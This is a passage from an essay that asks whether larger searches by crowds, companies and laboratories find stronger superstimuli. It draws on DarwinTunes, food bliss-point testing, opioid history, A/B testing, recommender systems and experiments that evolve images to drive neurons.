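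The researchers collected new ratings of 2,000 loops from throughout the run. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 or 600 generations and then leveled off. Music-analysis software found that the chords also became clearer and the rhythms more complex over the same period. By generation 100, both measures were well above those of a comparison population that had bred without listeners.

The loops probably stopped improving before they reached the best music possible in eight seconds. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the researchers estimated where appeal would peak, given the chords and rhythms people liked, and found that the loops had not got there. The main problem was that offspring resembled their parents less as the loops became more intricate. For example, a child might inherit two bass lines and no tune. Mutations may also have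 done more damage to intricate loops than to simple ones. The BEACON Center, a research center that studies evolution, describes a commentary by Chris Adami that attributes much of the problem to the way breeding mixed the loops. Clear chords and complex rhythms tended to occur together, and breeding kept separating them. The DarwinTunes team later switched to a method that mixes like with like.

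Natural selection faces the same limit when copying errors undo its gains. This limit also helps explain why recipes, sheet music and source code matter so much, since they let people change one part of a good thing while keeping the rest.

The search was surprisingly small. Keeping the better half of a batch supplies one bit of selection, and each batch covered a fifth of the population. In principle, about 70 rounds could supply as much selection as picking the best of 12,000 random loops, roughly the number produced in the first 600 generations. The real process worked, but much less efficiently, because a typical loop got only one or two ratings and its survival depended on the taste of whoever happened to be listening.

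Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) mentions that the developers of DarwinTunes already knew their program could make pretty good music with a single user. They wanted to find out whether it could also do so with hundreds of people whose preferences differed. The average listener gave about 12 ratings, and all 85,533 ratings amount to around 190 hours of listening, which one person could get through in five working weeks. So DarwinTunes supports the claim that populations can search this way, and it counts somewhat against the claim that individuals can't. The software produced the variants and kept them in order, which are the tasks that most handicap a person working alone.

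The result was also far from a superstimulus. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, compared it to electronic dance music and said you wouldn't want to listen to it all night. His colleague Robert MacCallum said that more pleasing "is not the same as a Mahler symphony." Selection by thousands of people had turned noise into agreeable, familiar-sounding music, but then progress stalled. To reach something more extreme than existing music, a search would have to start from that music.

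### When culture keeps the wrong thing

The anthropologist Manvir Singh thinks much of human culture developed in a broadly similar way, through a process he calls subjective selection. People make, adopt and keep whatever seems to them to serve their goals, such as calming a baby or curing an illness. A lullaby that calms babies will survive, but so can a rain dance, as long as it seems like something that would bring rain.

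A culture selects for what impresses its members, which is not always what works. Saral, Singh and colleagues, in *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, tested how much the two can differ. They asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients. The best solution was a dull one, giving each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. Participants worked in chains of four generations, with three people per generation. They had six tries, saw a somewhat noisy score after each, and then wrote advice for the next generation.

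Half of the participants had only gray plants, and their scores rose by about 17 points per generation as they gradually switched to cheap blue nutrients. The other half had colorful plants, and many of them could not resist matching the colors, giving red nutrients to red plants and a mix of red and blue to purple ones. Matching cost about five times as much as the best solution, yet it was the solution people most often passed on, and scores in these chains did not significantly improve. The participants with colorful plants chose the highest scorer to learn from 78% of the time, slightly more often than those with gray plants. But they tried fewer different solutions, so the highest scorer had often done much the same as everyone else.

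People overestimated the value of color matching, which gave a mediocre reward, and they didn't explore enough to correct the estimate. Desserts are less prone to this error because the pleasure of eating one is itself the reward and arrives at once. Expectations can still stop people from trying a food. Slate Star Codex's reviewer recalls a guide in Thailand offering him a giant cricket. He believed that it was safe and that the guide found it delicious, but he still didn't eat it. Culture supplies most of the things a person tries, but it also rules out many things before anyone has tasted them.

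Humans therefore exploit their own biases differently from the way Tinbergen exploited a gull's. People can make superstimuli for themselves, sell them, recommend them and warn each other off them. Whether people adopt a superstimulus depends on its reputation, custom and price as well as on how rewarding it is. Once some people adopt it, it can spread to others who would never have come up with it.

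A culture may not reach the extremes even if it is given enough time. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2026) simulates societies whose techniques and needs can both change. A society earns resources when its techniques fit its needs, and spends resources to change either. Most of the simulated societies ran out of resources and got stuck. Unlimited growth was very rare and happened only when techniques and needs shaped each other. The model is highly abstract and represents a whole culture as a string of ones and zeros. Still, it suggests that we shouldn't treat a few thousand years of rapid invention as the normal result of leaving people together.

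### Large leaps and herds

The account so far describes many people making small changes. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, complained to Inside Science that DarwinTunes gives everyone the same limited role, even brilliant musicians. She suggested that composers such as Bach and Beethoven might be more like meteors that change the course of evolution. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* relays a related criticism, that real music changes much more because the people who make it deliberately reshape it than because of random mutation.

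This is a serious problem for any version of premise 2 that leaves no room for individual talent. Games are an even better example than symphonies. In 1984 the Soviet programmer Alexey Pajitnov wrote the first version of Tetris, which has kept people up at night ever since. He did this without a crowd of raters guiding him through thousands of generations. He could produce variants himself, judge them by playing them in his head or on the screen, and keep only the ones that weren't dull.

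But Pajitnov began with a computer, a programming language and an old kind of puzzle about fitting together shapes made of five squares. Had he been born 10,000 years earlier, he might have invented a good game with pebbles, but not Tetris. A single person can take a very large last step if other people have already taken the earlier ones. Premise 2 is false if it means that no individual inside a rich culture can find a new peak, but it is much easier to defend if "alone" means without anything inherited from others.

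Crowds can also be misled by popularity. The listeners in DarwinTunes couldn't see one another's votes, but customers usually know what is popular. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which Matthew Salganik and colleagues created artificial markets for songs. When people could see what others had chosen, success became more unequal and harder to predict. A hit in such a market may owe its position partly to early luck, so popularity can be a poor guide to what people enjoy most.

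Salganik's listeners could only choose among existing songs. Gautheron and colleagues tested what happens when people also make the next round of products. They set up 128 separate markets for black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels and ran each for 60 generations, with 1,008 participants in total. Each participant saw up to 12 recent pictures, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels and added the result to the market, aiming to make something that later participants would pick. In half of the markets, participants could also see how often others had picked each picture.

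Seeing the popularity counts made the markets less varied and slowed change. People tended to build on pictures that were already popular, mostly when they would otherwise have chosen at random. They also designed more cautiously. Their odds of turning a picture into something fundamentally different fell by about 16%, and their odds of extending a pattern already in it rose by about 18%. For the first 48 generations, other people rated their pictures as less creative and less attractive than those from markets without counts.

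Extending a popular pattern can lead to a superstimulus if people's reward functions happen to respond to that pattern. Gautheron and colleagues compare this process to the evolution of exaggerated ornaments in animals, where a trait and the preference for it strengthen each other. But here the exaggeration did not make the pictures more appealing. A group can push a feature to an extreme just because it was popular before.

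The disadvantage shrank in the last 12 generations and may have reversed, though there is too little data to be sure. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that most bold changes improve poor pictures but spoil good ones, so cautious designers fall behind at first and later protect what the market has already found. Popularity would then help keep good variants but hinder the production of new ones. A company can partly avoid this harm by testing its products on people who don't know what others chose.

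## How do companies and laboratories search for what people cannot resist?

Food companies test products by paying ordinary people to taste one version after another and rate each one. Howard Moskowitz, an American market researcher with a doctorate in experimental psychology, has used such tests to improve soups, pizzas, pickles and spaghetti sauce.

### The top of the curve

Moskowitz began with sugar water. In an interview with Retro Report, he describes giving people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asking them to rate how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. People like a drink more as it gets sweeter, up to a middle level, and then they like it less. The food industry calls the level people like most the bliss point.

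The simplest curve with this shape is a quadratic. If x is the percentage of sugar, then

liking = a + bx − cx²

and the top of the curve is at x = b/(2c). Ratings of eight solutions are enough to estimate a, b and c, and the top may fall between two of the solutions, at a strength that nobody has tasted. With invented values of a = 20, b = 12 and c = 0.6, the best drink contains 10% sugar and scores 80.

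In *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*, the journalist Michael Moss (2013) follows one such project from start to finish. In the early 2000s Coca-Cola and Pepsi released many new flavors, and Dr Pepper began losing market share. Its owner, Cadbury Schweppes, responded with a bright red soda called Red Fusion, which customers hated. In 2004 the company hired Moskowitz to find a cherry and vanilla version that people would like.

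Moskowitz varied three ingredients in Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper: a cherry flavoring, a vanilla flavoring and the sweet syrup that gives Dr Pepper its taste. He tested 61 slightly different formulas, 31 regular and 30 diet. Tasters in four American cities did 3,904 tastings, an average of 64 per formula, and rested five minutes between sips to let their taste buds recover. After each sample they scored how much they liked it, how strong it tasted and how likely they were to buy it, among other things. Moskowitz then used a computer to turn the scores into curves showing how liking changed with each ingredient. The drink sold far better than Cadbury had expected.

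This was a small search. DarwinTunes collected more than twenty times as many ratings, and its music stopped improving once it reached agreeable loops. But Moskowitz started from a drink that people already loved, and he could calculate the best mixture rather than find it by chance. A quadratic in three ingredients has only ten coefficients, which can be estimated from a few dozen formulas, while trying every combination of 100 levels of each ingredient would take a million. The shortcut depends on the real curve being smooth, with a single peak somewhere near the formulas that people tasted, so it works well for refining an existing product but poorly for discovering a new kind of food.

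The bliss point also shows that the usual account of sweetness is too simple, because people's liking for sweetness has an upper limit, much as the gulls' preference for light eggs did. A typical cola is about 11% sugar, far less than honey.

Moskowitz learned early on that people don't necessarily eat the most of the foods they like best. When he worked for the US Army, soldiers loved strongly flavored dishes such as turkey tetrazzini at first but soon tired of them, an effect psychologists call sensory-specific satiety. They could keep eating white bread, though it never excited them. Moss reports that the biggest hits, such as Coca-Cola and Doritos, are interesting enough to attract people but have no single dominant flavor that would make them want to stop. A company that wants to sell more soda therefore has a reason to avoid the most intense taste.

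### From the poppy to the nitazenes

Drugs have moved much further from anything in nature. People first domesticated the opium poppy in Europe around 6000 BCE, according to *Heroin and its metabolites*, which rejects the common story that opium production spread from Mesopotamia. Chemists have since isolated or made a series of stronger drugs that act on the same receptors in the brain. Most of the dates below come from *Synthetic opioids* (Shafi, Berry and colleagues, 2022), heroin's potency from the *Heroin drug profile* by the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), and the range for nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, from *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects*.

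| Drug | First isolated or made | Potency compared with morphine |
|---|---|---|
| Morphine (from opium) | 1805 | 1 |
| Heroin | 1874 | 2–3 times |
| Fentanyl | 1959 | 50–100 times |
| Nitazenes | Late 1950s | About equal to 1,000 times |

Chemists made the first nitazenes at about the same time as fentanyl, although the table looks like a steady climb. Pereira, Quintas and Neng (2025) explain in *Nitazenes* that the Swiss company CIBA was looking for new painkillers. One nitazene, clonitazene, reached trials in 363 people, according to *Behavioural Effects and Naloxone Effectiveness With New Synthetic Opioids*. Another, etonitazene, was about 1,000 times as potent as morphine. No nitazene was ever approved as a medicine, because the risks were too great, and an international treaty put both drugs under control in 1961.

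Almost nothing happened with nitazenes for decades. Pereira and colleagues mention ten deaths in Moscow in 1998 and one man's private production in Utah in 2003. Nitazenes reached illicit markets in Europe and North America in 2019, after governments had banned fentanyl and its relatives as a class. Illicit chemists looking for a replacement went back to the old pharmacology literature and found the results of a search that had ended sixty years earlier.

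Older opioids also spread long after people had discovered them. *Switzerland's Dependence on a Diamorphine Monopoly* notes that Bayer began selling heroin in 1898, 24 years after an English chemist first made it. Widespread recreational use of opium seems to have followed the introduction of the tobacco pipe in Southeast Asia and of laudanum, a standardized extract in alcohol, in Europe. Morphine became popular after the hypodermic syringe was invented. Finding a molecule is therefore only part of the search, because people may also need a way of taking it, a reason to sell it and somebody to bring it to them.

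CIBA's researchers rejected the nitazenes as medicines, but traffickers judge drugs partly by how easily they can hide and move them. If the cost of smuggling is proportional to weight, a drug 100 times as potent costs a hundredth as much to move per dose. Drug researchers call the resulting shift toward compact, potent drugs the "Iron Law of Prohibition."

Potency is a poor measure of reward because it describes how little of a drug produces a given effect, and someone who uses a stronger drug can take less of it. Many nitazenes activate the opioid receptor unusually strongly, but this doesn't show that people enjoy them more than heroin. Many buyers don't know they are taking one, because sellers mix nitazenes into other drugs or press them into fake oxycodone pills. The opioid sequence is good evidence that people can make opioids far stronger than those a poppy produces, but weaker evidence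 that each step brought more pleasure.

### One new drug a week

Official counts of new psychoactive substances give a rough idea of how fast this search is running. These substances are recently introduced recreational drugs that international treaties often do not yet cover. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, 2026) received reports of 50 that were new to Europe in 2025, about one a week, and now monitors 1,050. In its *World Drug Report 2026*, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) puts the number on the global market in 2024 at 755, including 118 that authorities had never identified before. Police and customs officers now find five times as many different drugs in seizures as they did before 2000, according to UN News (2026).

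These figures count only the drugs that reached the market and that a laboratory then recognized. They leave out drugs that chemists made and discarded, and any that nobody has tested for yet. Most of the drugs that reach the market remain minor. Authorities detected about 400 previously reported substances in Europe in 2024, but five of them made up almost 90% of the weight that EU law enforcement agencies reported. Weight understates the importance of potent opioids, since a few kilograms can supply an enormous number of doses.

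Bans affect which candidates sellers try next. EUDA credits legal controls with reducing the number of new substances that appear each year, especially in the families they target, such as fentanyl derivatives and synthetic versions of cannabis. But since 2019 nitazenes have largely replaced fentanyl derivatives among Europe's new opioids. China, an important source country, banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and a third family, the orphines, is now appearing. EUDA (2026) said in a news release that nine new orphines had appeared since 2024, and that countries had linked 18 deaths to the family by January 2026.

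UNODC (2026) describes this pattern as "adaptive substitution." The most common orphine had been spreading since 2024, before the Chinese ban, so the ban alone probably didn't create the orphine market. Sellers may have expected the law to change, or may have been trying several drug families anyway.

A ban can also move production instead of changing the product. China restricted synthetic cannabinoids in 2021, and supplies to Europe fell. Police have since found signs that manufacturers now make some of the same compounds in Europe. In other cases the product changes only slightly. HHC, a modified cannabis compound, came under international control in December 2025, and shops already sell close relatives of it. Manufacturers can get around a rule that names particular molecules by making a similar one, but they have to search further from the original when the rule covers a whole family.

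### Testing on everyone who opens the app

A food company has to pay its tasters, but an online company can test its products on customers as they use them, often without their noticing. In a randomized test, often called an A/B test, the company shows one version to randomly chosen users and another to the rest. It then keeps the version that does better on some measure, such as the share of players who return to a game the next day.

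Large numbers of users allow a company to detect tiny improvements. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who currently return and d is the change the company wants to detect. Suppose 40% of players return the next day. To detect an increase to 42%, the company needs about 9,600 players in each group. To detect an increase to 40.4%, it needs about 240,000. No single player, and no small group of friends, could tell that the second change had made the game more compelling. But a company with millions of players can detect it, keep it and look for the next one. Seventy improvements of 1% each would double a measure if they added up perfectly, though in practice they often overlap.

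Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke reported in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than 10,000 of these tests a year. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, only about 10% to 20% of the tests produced a positive result. Experienced designers are evidently not very good at predicting what users will respond to, which is why the companies test so much. Many of the tests concern advertisements, shopping pages or search results, so the totals do not measure how hard companies search for compulsive products.

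Game companies have used customer data in much the same way. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2011 that analysts at Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, noticed that players of its fish-tank game were buying far more translucent anglerfish than other creatures. Without needing to know why players wanted translucent fish, Zynga's artists then drew more translucent sea creatures, and these also sold.

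Ranking systems take this further by searching separately for each user. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's version. One program narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred that a viewer might want. A second predicted how long the viewer would watch each one and ranked them by that prediction. The engineers chose watch time over clicks because ranking by clicks favored videos with misleading titles that people soon abandoned. Each viewing supplied more data for later predictions.

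Someone who swipes to a new video every 20 seconds gives the platform 180 reactions in an hour. At that rate, 475 people produce as many reactions in an hour as DarwinTunes collected ratings in its entire run, and the largest platforms have more than a billion users. Most of what the recommendation system retains is knowledge about people. It may never make a video itself, but video makers can see which of their videos it promotes and make more like them.

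There is good evidence that people use these products more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song describe an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. While the payments lasted, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, use was still 19 minutes a day lower, which suggests that earlier use had been partly a habit.

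Other participants received no payment, only a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, though it should have made little difference if people were already using their phones as much as they wished. Using a mathematical model, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the effects of the payments and limits.

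More recent survey data suggest the same for teenagers. In 2024 the European office of the World Health Organization reported that 11% of adolescents across 44 countries and regions showed signs of problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. The survey relies on self-reports, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which began between the two dates, may have contributed to the increase. Neither the survey nor the experiment shows how much of the problem comes from product testing and ranking, and people also lose sleep over novels that no one optimized in this way.

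### Why companies keep searching

The economist Friedrich Hayek described competition as a search in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He argued that there would be no point in holding a race if everyone already knew which athlete was fastest. Similarly, there would be little need for rival firms to find out which goods people wanted and how to produce them most cheaply if somebody already knew. Competition is useful because its results are unpredictable. This fits Byrnes's forecaster, who could have understood human taste fairly well and still failed to predict the products that a market would arrive at.

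Hayek mostly thought such discoveries were good for people, and many are. Moss quotes the writer Malcolm Gladwell's account of how Moskowitz studied spaghetti sauce for the Prego brand in the early 1980s and found that about a third of Americans liked it extra chunky. No supermarket sold a sauce like that. Prego introduced one and did extremely well. The story also shows that competing companies can overlook an obvious product for a long time, since chunky sauce requires no new technology.

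In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the Nobel Prize-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller accept the idea of competition as a search but draw a darker conclusion. They compare a market to supermarket checkouts, where lines tend to be equally long because shoppers quickly join any shorter one. Companies take up unusual opportunities for profit just as quickly. Akerlof and Shiller conclude that if people have a weakness someone can profit from, somebody will exploit it, and an honest seller who refuses leaves the opportunity to another. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells very large, sweet cinnamon rolls where passersby can smell them.

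Their argument requires only that many sellers try different things and that customers' weaknesses show up in what they buy. Nobody has to be wicked or even especially clever. The argument is a more general version of Yudkowsky's race between candy makers. Its prediction is rather loose because it doesn't specify how long a weakness can go unexploited, and the example of chunky sauce suggests that this can be a long time.

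Moss describes a meeting in Minneapolis in April 1999, where executives from America's largest food companies discussed obesity. Michael Mudd, a vice president of Kraft, proposed that they use less salt, sugar and fat, perhaps with limits for the entire industry. According to three participants, Stephen Sanger, the head of General Mills, replied that people bought what tasted good and that his company would not change the recipes behind its success. His reply more or less ended the meeting. Armstrong's remedy for siren worlds was to stop at a result that is good enough. The food companies had a chance to agree on something similar, but General Mills, which had the most to lose, refused.

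### Profit is not pleasure

The main objection to using markets as evidence is that companies search for profit. They look for things they can make cheaply and sell legally, and that customers will buy again. The most rewarding experience possible might meet none of these conditions.

Cost moves the most profitable recipe away from the one people like best. In the earlier example, people liked the drink best at 10% sugar. Suppose that each point of liking brings in one cent and each percentage point of sugar costs 1.2 cents. Profit is then highest at 9% sugar, where liking is 79.4 instead of 80. The same happens with any smooth curve, because near the top a small cut in the ingredient hardly reduces liking but still saves money. Moskowitz found a real example in the Dr Pepper data. Liking for the syrup changed little near its peak, so the company could use 1.69 milliliters instead of 2 and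 get the same effect, saving millions of dollars.

This kind of gap is small, and the company stays close to the peak it has found. Moss sees little gap. In *How do ultra-processed foods get us to overeat?*, an article from the American consumer group CSPI, he says that companies have scientists devising formulas for "the biggest wow" in the brain. In his own Dr Pepper story, though, the same scientists cut back the most expensive part of the formula once they know where its appeal starts to fade.

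An intense reward can remain unsold for decades after scientists discover it. More than seventy years after Olds and Milner's experiment with rats, no company sells brain electrodes to healthy people for pleasure. The surgery is expensive and risky, regulators would not allow it, and the idea would horrify most people. Fentanyl sellers face a different limit, because they lose customers who die, but this has not kept the drug off the street.

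Companies can also profit from holding people's attention without pleasing them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. The ranking system promoted angry political posts that users said they didn't prefer. Clicks and replies had become a stand-in for satisfaction, and as Goodhart's law describes, they stopped measuring it well once the system optimized for them.

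In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that college students wanted, on average, $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram if their fellow students stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok together, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Many used the apps mostly because others did. So heavy use does not prove that a product triggers strong reward, and some of what looks like a superstimulus may be a fear of missing out.

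The objection means that existing products don't reliably show where the peaks of the human reward function are. Companies have reached some very rewarding things, stopped well short of others, and found ways to make money that have little to do with reward. This weakens the third premise if the premise means that populations have found the highest peaks. It is less of a problem for the claim that they found peaks far outside ancestral experience, which is all that Byrnes's examples require. Since the obstacles are things like price, law and disgust, they give no reason to think that a searcher free of them would stop in the same places.

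### Searching for ways to resist

People also look for protection against products they find hard to resist. Examples include the limits that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested, nicotine patches, and phones that cannot open a browser. Demand for such tools is probably lower than it should be, because the same experiment suggested that people partly underestimate their own self-control problems, and people who expect to stop on their own see no reason to buy help.

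The most successful recent remedy changes the person rather than the product. Drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, reduce appetite by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021), by John Wilding and colleagues, reports a trial of 1,961 adults in which people taking the drug lost 14.9% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those taking a placebo. Participants who stopped taking it regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year.

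The same drugs may weaken other appetites. In a trial published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 people with alcohol use disorder either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on drinking days, though they did not drink on fewer days. The trial was small and short, but it raises the possibility that one drug could work against several superstimuli.

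A search for remedies can produce new problems. *The opioid receptor* notes that historians generally see the first synthesis of heroin as an attempt to find something less addictive than morphine. Researchers are now looking among the nitazenes for a drug that could treat both pain and opioid addiction. They can test it far better than the Victorians could, but heroin's history is a good reason to wait for long trials in people before calling it a solution.

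In *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, Yong and Kanazawa describe a cycle that they think never ends. Technology meets a need, then overstimulates or understimulates some evolved response, and people invent more technology to deal with the result. A house kept our ancestors safe, for example, but people then added a couch, a television and a remote control, and now they need exercise. Yong and Kanazawa have a point, but their conclusion depends partly on how they define a match. They count a technology as a match only if it creates no new problem, and hardly anything that changes people's lives could pass that test. A remedy can leave people much better off even if its side effects need treatment.

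Governments can also change what companies search for. In 2016 the British government announced a tax on sugary soft drinks, which took effect in 2018. It applied to drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, so manufacturers could avoid it by changing their recipes. Peter Scarborough and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 49% of soft drinks would have been over the threshold in early 2019 without the tax. The actual figure was 15%. Many manufacturers replaced the sugar with artificial sweeteners, so the drinks still tasted sweet but had fewer calories. Unlike a drug ban, the tax gave sellers an easy, legal and less harmful alternative.

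## Do stronger searches find stronger stimuli when this is tested?

We can't tell from the history of sodas and opioids how much of their appeal comes from search, because the companies and chemists who tried the most candidates also had more money, better equipment and wider distribution than anyone before them. A cleaner test would change only how long a search runs and measure how strongly its best result triggers a response. Neuroscientists have come close to running this test on brain cells in monkeys and mice.

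### Breeding pictures for a brain cell

A neuron in the visual part of the brain fires more for some pictures than for others. Researchers traditionally learned which ones by testing pictures they had picked by hand. But there are about 10^3010 possible black-and-white pictures of just 100 by 100 pixels, so a hand-picked set could easily miss the ones that make the neuron fire most.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of search as DarwinTunes, with a neuron's firing in place of listeners' ratings. A generator, a neural network trained on more than a million photographs, turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. A monkey looked at 40 of these pictures, each for a tenth of a second, while an electrode recorded how much the neuron fired. An algorithm then kept the ten best lists and bred 30 new ones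 by mixing and mutating lists that scored well. The search started from random gray textures and ran for up to 250 generations, which took between one and three hours.

The researchers ran this loop 46 times in six monkeys, on sites in a brain area that responds to complex shapes. Firing changed significantly during 45 of the runs, and the average gain was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The response to a fixed set of ordinary pictures barely changed. In 25 runs, responses to the best evolved picture and the best natural one differed significantly, and the evolved picture drew the stronger response in 24 of them. The other 21 runs showed no significant difference.

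One neuron, tested with 2,550 natural pictures, responded most to the faces and torsos of monkeys. For this neuron, the loop produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots, and repeat runs on other days produced something similar. Another site was an exception to the general pattern, responding slightly more to photographs of an animal caretaker in a mask and gown than to anything the loop produced. The evolved pictures for that site looked a little like the same person, so the search had moved toward the stronger stimulus without reaching it.

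Ponce and colleagues suggest that the evolved pictures may lie beyond anything an animal would normally encounter, along a direction the neuron already responds to. Ghirlanda and Enquist explain in much the same way why a candy bar is more appealing than ripe fruit. When the researchers moved, resized or rotated the pictures, the neurons' order of preference changed more for evolved pictures than for natural ones.

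However, the comparison with natural pictures isn't quite fair. A long run could show a neuron up to 10,000 pictures (some of them repeats), while the natural set contained at most 2,550, and in some runs only 108. Some of the advantage may have come from trying more pictures.

### When the gains run out

An artificial neuron never gets tired, so researchers can test it on far more pictures. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, ran the same kind of loop on units inside image-recognition networks. One of these units had learned to detect goldfish. Its results show what different searches achieved:

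| Search | Pictures tried | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 10,000 | 30.67 |
| Every photograph in a large collection | About 1.4 million | 40.55 |
| Evolved pictures | 10,000 | 72.42 |

Looking through about 140 times as many photographs raised the best response by a third. Xiao and Kreiman found that, across the units they tested, the best response to random photographs grew roughly with the logarithm of the number tried, as it would with one of the thinner tails described earlier. If that trend continued for the goldfish unit, matching the evolved picture would take more than ten trillion photographs. This extrapolation is very rough, but it gives an idea of how much testing a cumulative search can save.

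The searches in the table differ in two ways, though. The evolving search kept its partial successes, and it could also make pictures that no camera would take. The results don't show how much each difference contributed.

In the evolving search, the goldfish unit's response also leveled off at about generation 300 of 500, so the last 4,000 pictures raised it very little. Starting from different random pictures usually changed the final response by less than 10%.

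Noise made the search weaker. A real neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. When Xiao and Kreiman added realistic noise to their artificial units, the breeding loop still beat random sampling in most layers of the networks, but its advantage was no longer clear in the final layer of one network, which contained the goldfish unit. Another algorithm had beaten breeding in that layer without noise, but did worse than breeding once noise was added. An algorithm's strength as a search can therefore depend on how reliable the scores are.

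In real brains the gains level off sooner. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) analyzed 154 sessions in two macaques. Each session ran two searches side by side, one using a generator that makes texture-like pictures and the other using one that makes realistic pictures of objects. With the texture generator, successful searches reached 80% of their total gain after about 10 generations in the first visual area of the cortex, 14 in a middle area and 22 in a higher one. Each generation showed 25 to 40 pictures, so even searches in the higher area reached that point in fewer than 900 pictures.

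A search can level off because it has reached a peak or because it has got stuck before reaching one. To find out which, Wang and Ponce took the final picture from searches with the object generator and altered it step by step in many directions. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that affected firing gave a bell-shaped curve, usually with its top close to the final picture, and only 12% gave a steady slope. After unsuccessful searches, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% a slope, which suggests that these searches had not reached a peak.

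But even a successful search could only find pictures that its generator could draw. In the first visual area, the texture generator succeeded in all ten sessions and the object generator in none. In middle-area sessions where both succeeded, the texture pictures ended at about 90% of the session's highest firing and the object pictures at 78%. Running the object search for more generations would probably not have closed that gap. Similarly, a soda company that has perfected its mix of three flavorings could still do better by adding a fourth.

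### Searching inside a model

Two other groups did most of their searching without an animal. They first recorded how neurons responded to ordinary pictures and fitted a neural network to predict those responses. They then used the network to search for pictures predicted to cause strong firing, and showed the animal only the pictures with the strongest predicted responses.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used computer-generated pictures to push neurons in monkeys beyond their naturally occurring levels of firing. An early version, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2018), describes the program, which started from random pixels and made 700 small changes, each in the direction that most increased the predicted firing. It did this from five starting points for each recording site.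 The resulting pictures drove 29 of 45 sites in one monkey, and 12 of 17 in the other, past the highest rate they had shown for any of 640 natural-looking pictures. When the program also had to keep neighboring sites quiet, its pictures exceeded that rate at only 14 sites in the first monkey and 5 in the second.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded how neurons in mice responded to 5,000 photographs. They trained their network overnight and, over the following days, showed each neuron the picture designed for it. They also searched 5,000 new photographs for the best natural alternative, cropped to the same size and position and adjusted to the same contrast. In the mouse used for this comparison, 114 of 150 neurons responded more to the designed picture, and the difference was statistically significant for 52. Another 11 neurons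 responded significantly more to the photograph. The network predicted that only about two photographs in 5,000 would produce more than three-quarters of the response to the designed picture.

The stronger search found a stronger stimulus, but the designed pictures were not much stranger than natural ones. They had sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and the best cropped photographs looked strikingly like them. These neurons belong to the first visual area, which responds to small details that are common in natural scenes. Searches from different starting points also produced nearly the same picture, so a longer search in the same network would probably have gained little. However, Walker and colleagues went through the cycle of recording, modeling and testing only once, so they did not see whether a second cycle would have improved on the first.

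### Firing is not reward

These results don't show that the animals enjoyed the pictures. Visual neurons help an animal recognize what it sees, so a neuron may fire strongly at a snake without the animal liking snakes. The monkeys also didn't behave as if the pictures were very rewarding. Bashivan and colleagues gave them water for keeping their eyes still, and the length of Ponce's sessions depended on how long each monkey was willing to do so.

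The experiments are still useful because a neuron's response to pictures resembles a reward function in one way. Evolution and experience shaped it on natural scenes, and it had not been tested on most of the pictures a generator can make. For many neurons, though not all, search found pictures that produced stronger responses than any of the natural pictures tested. Reward may not have peaks of the same height, however, and a search for it may not level off as quickly.

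Some researchers have begun to apply the method to brain regions involved in human emotion. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) fitted models to people's amygdala responses and then evolved pictures to strongly activate the models. Because the models scored the pictures, the search itself shows only what activates the models, not what activates a person's amygdala. The amygdala also responds to both threatening and rewarding things, so even a picture that strongly activated a real one might be frightening rather than pleasant.

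### What happens when people eat the products

Supermarket food is closer to the original argument because companies have spent decades finding out what people will buy. Several trials have compared diets of mostly ultra-processed foods, such as packaged snacks and ready meals, with diets of mostly simpler foods.

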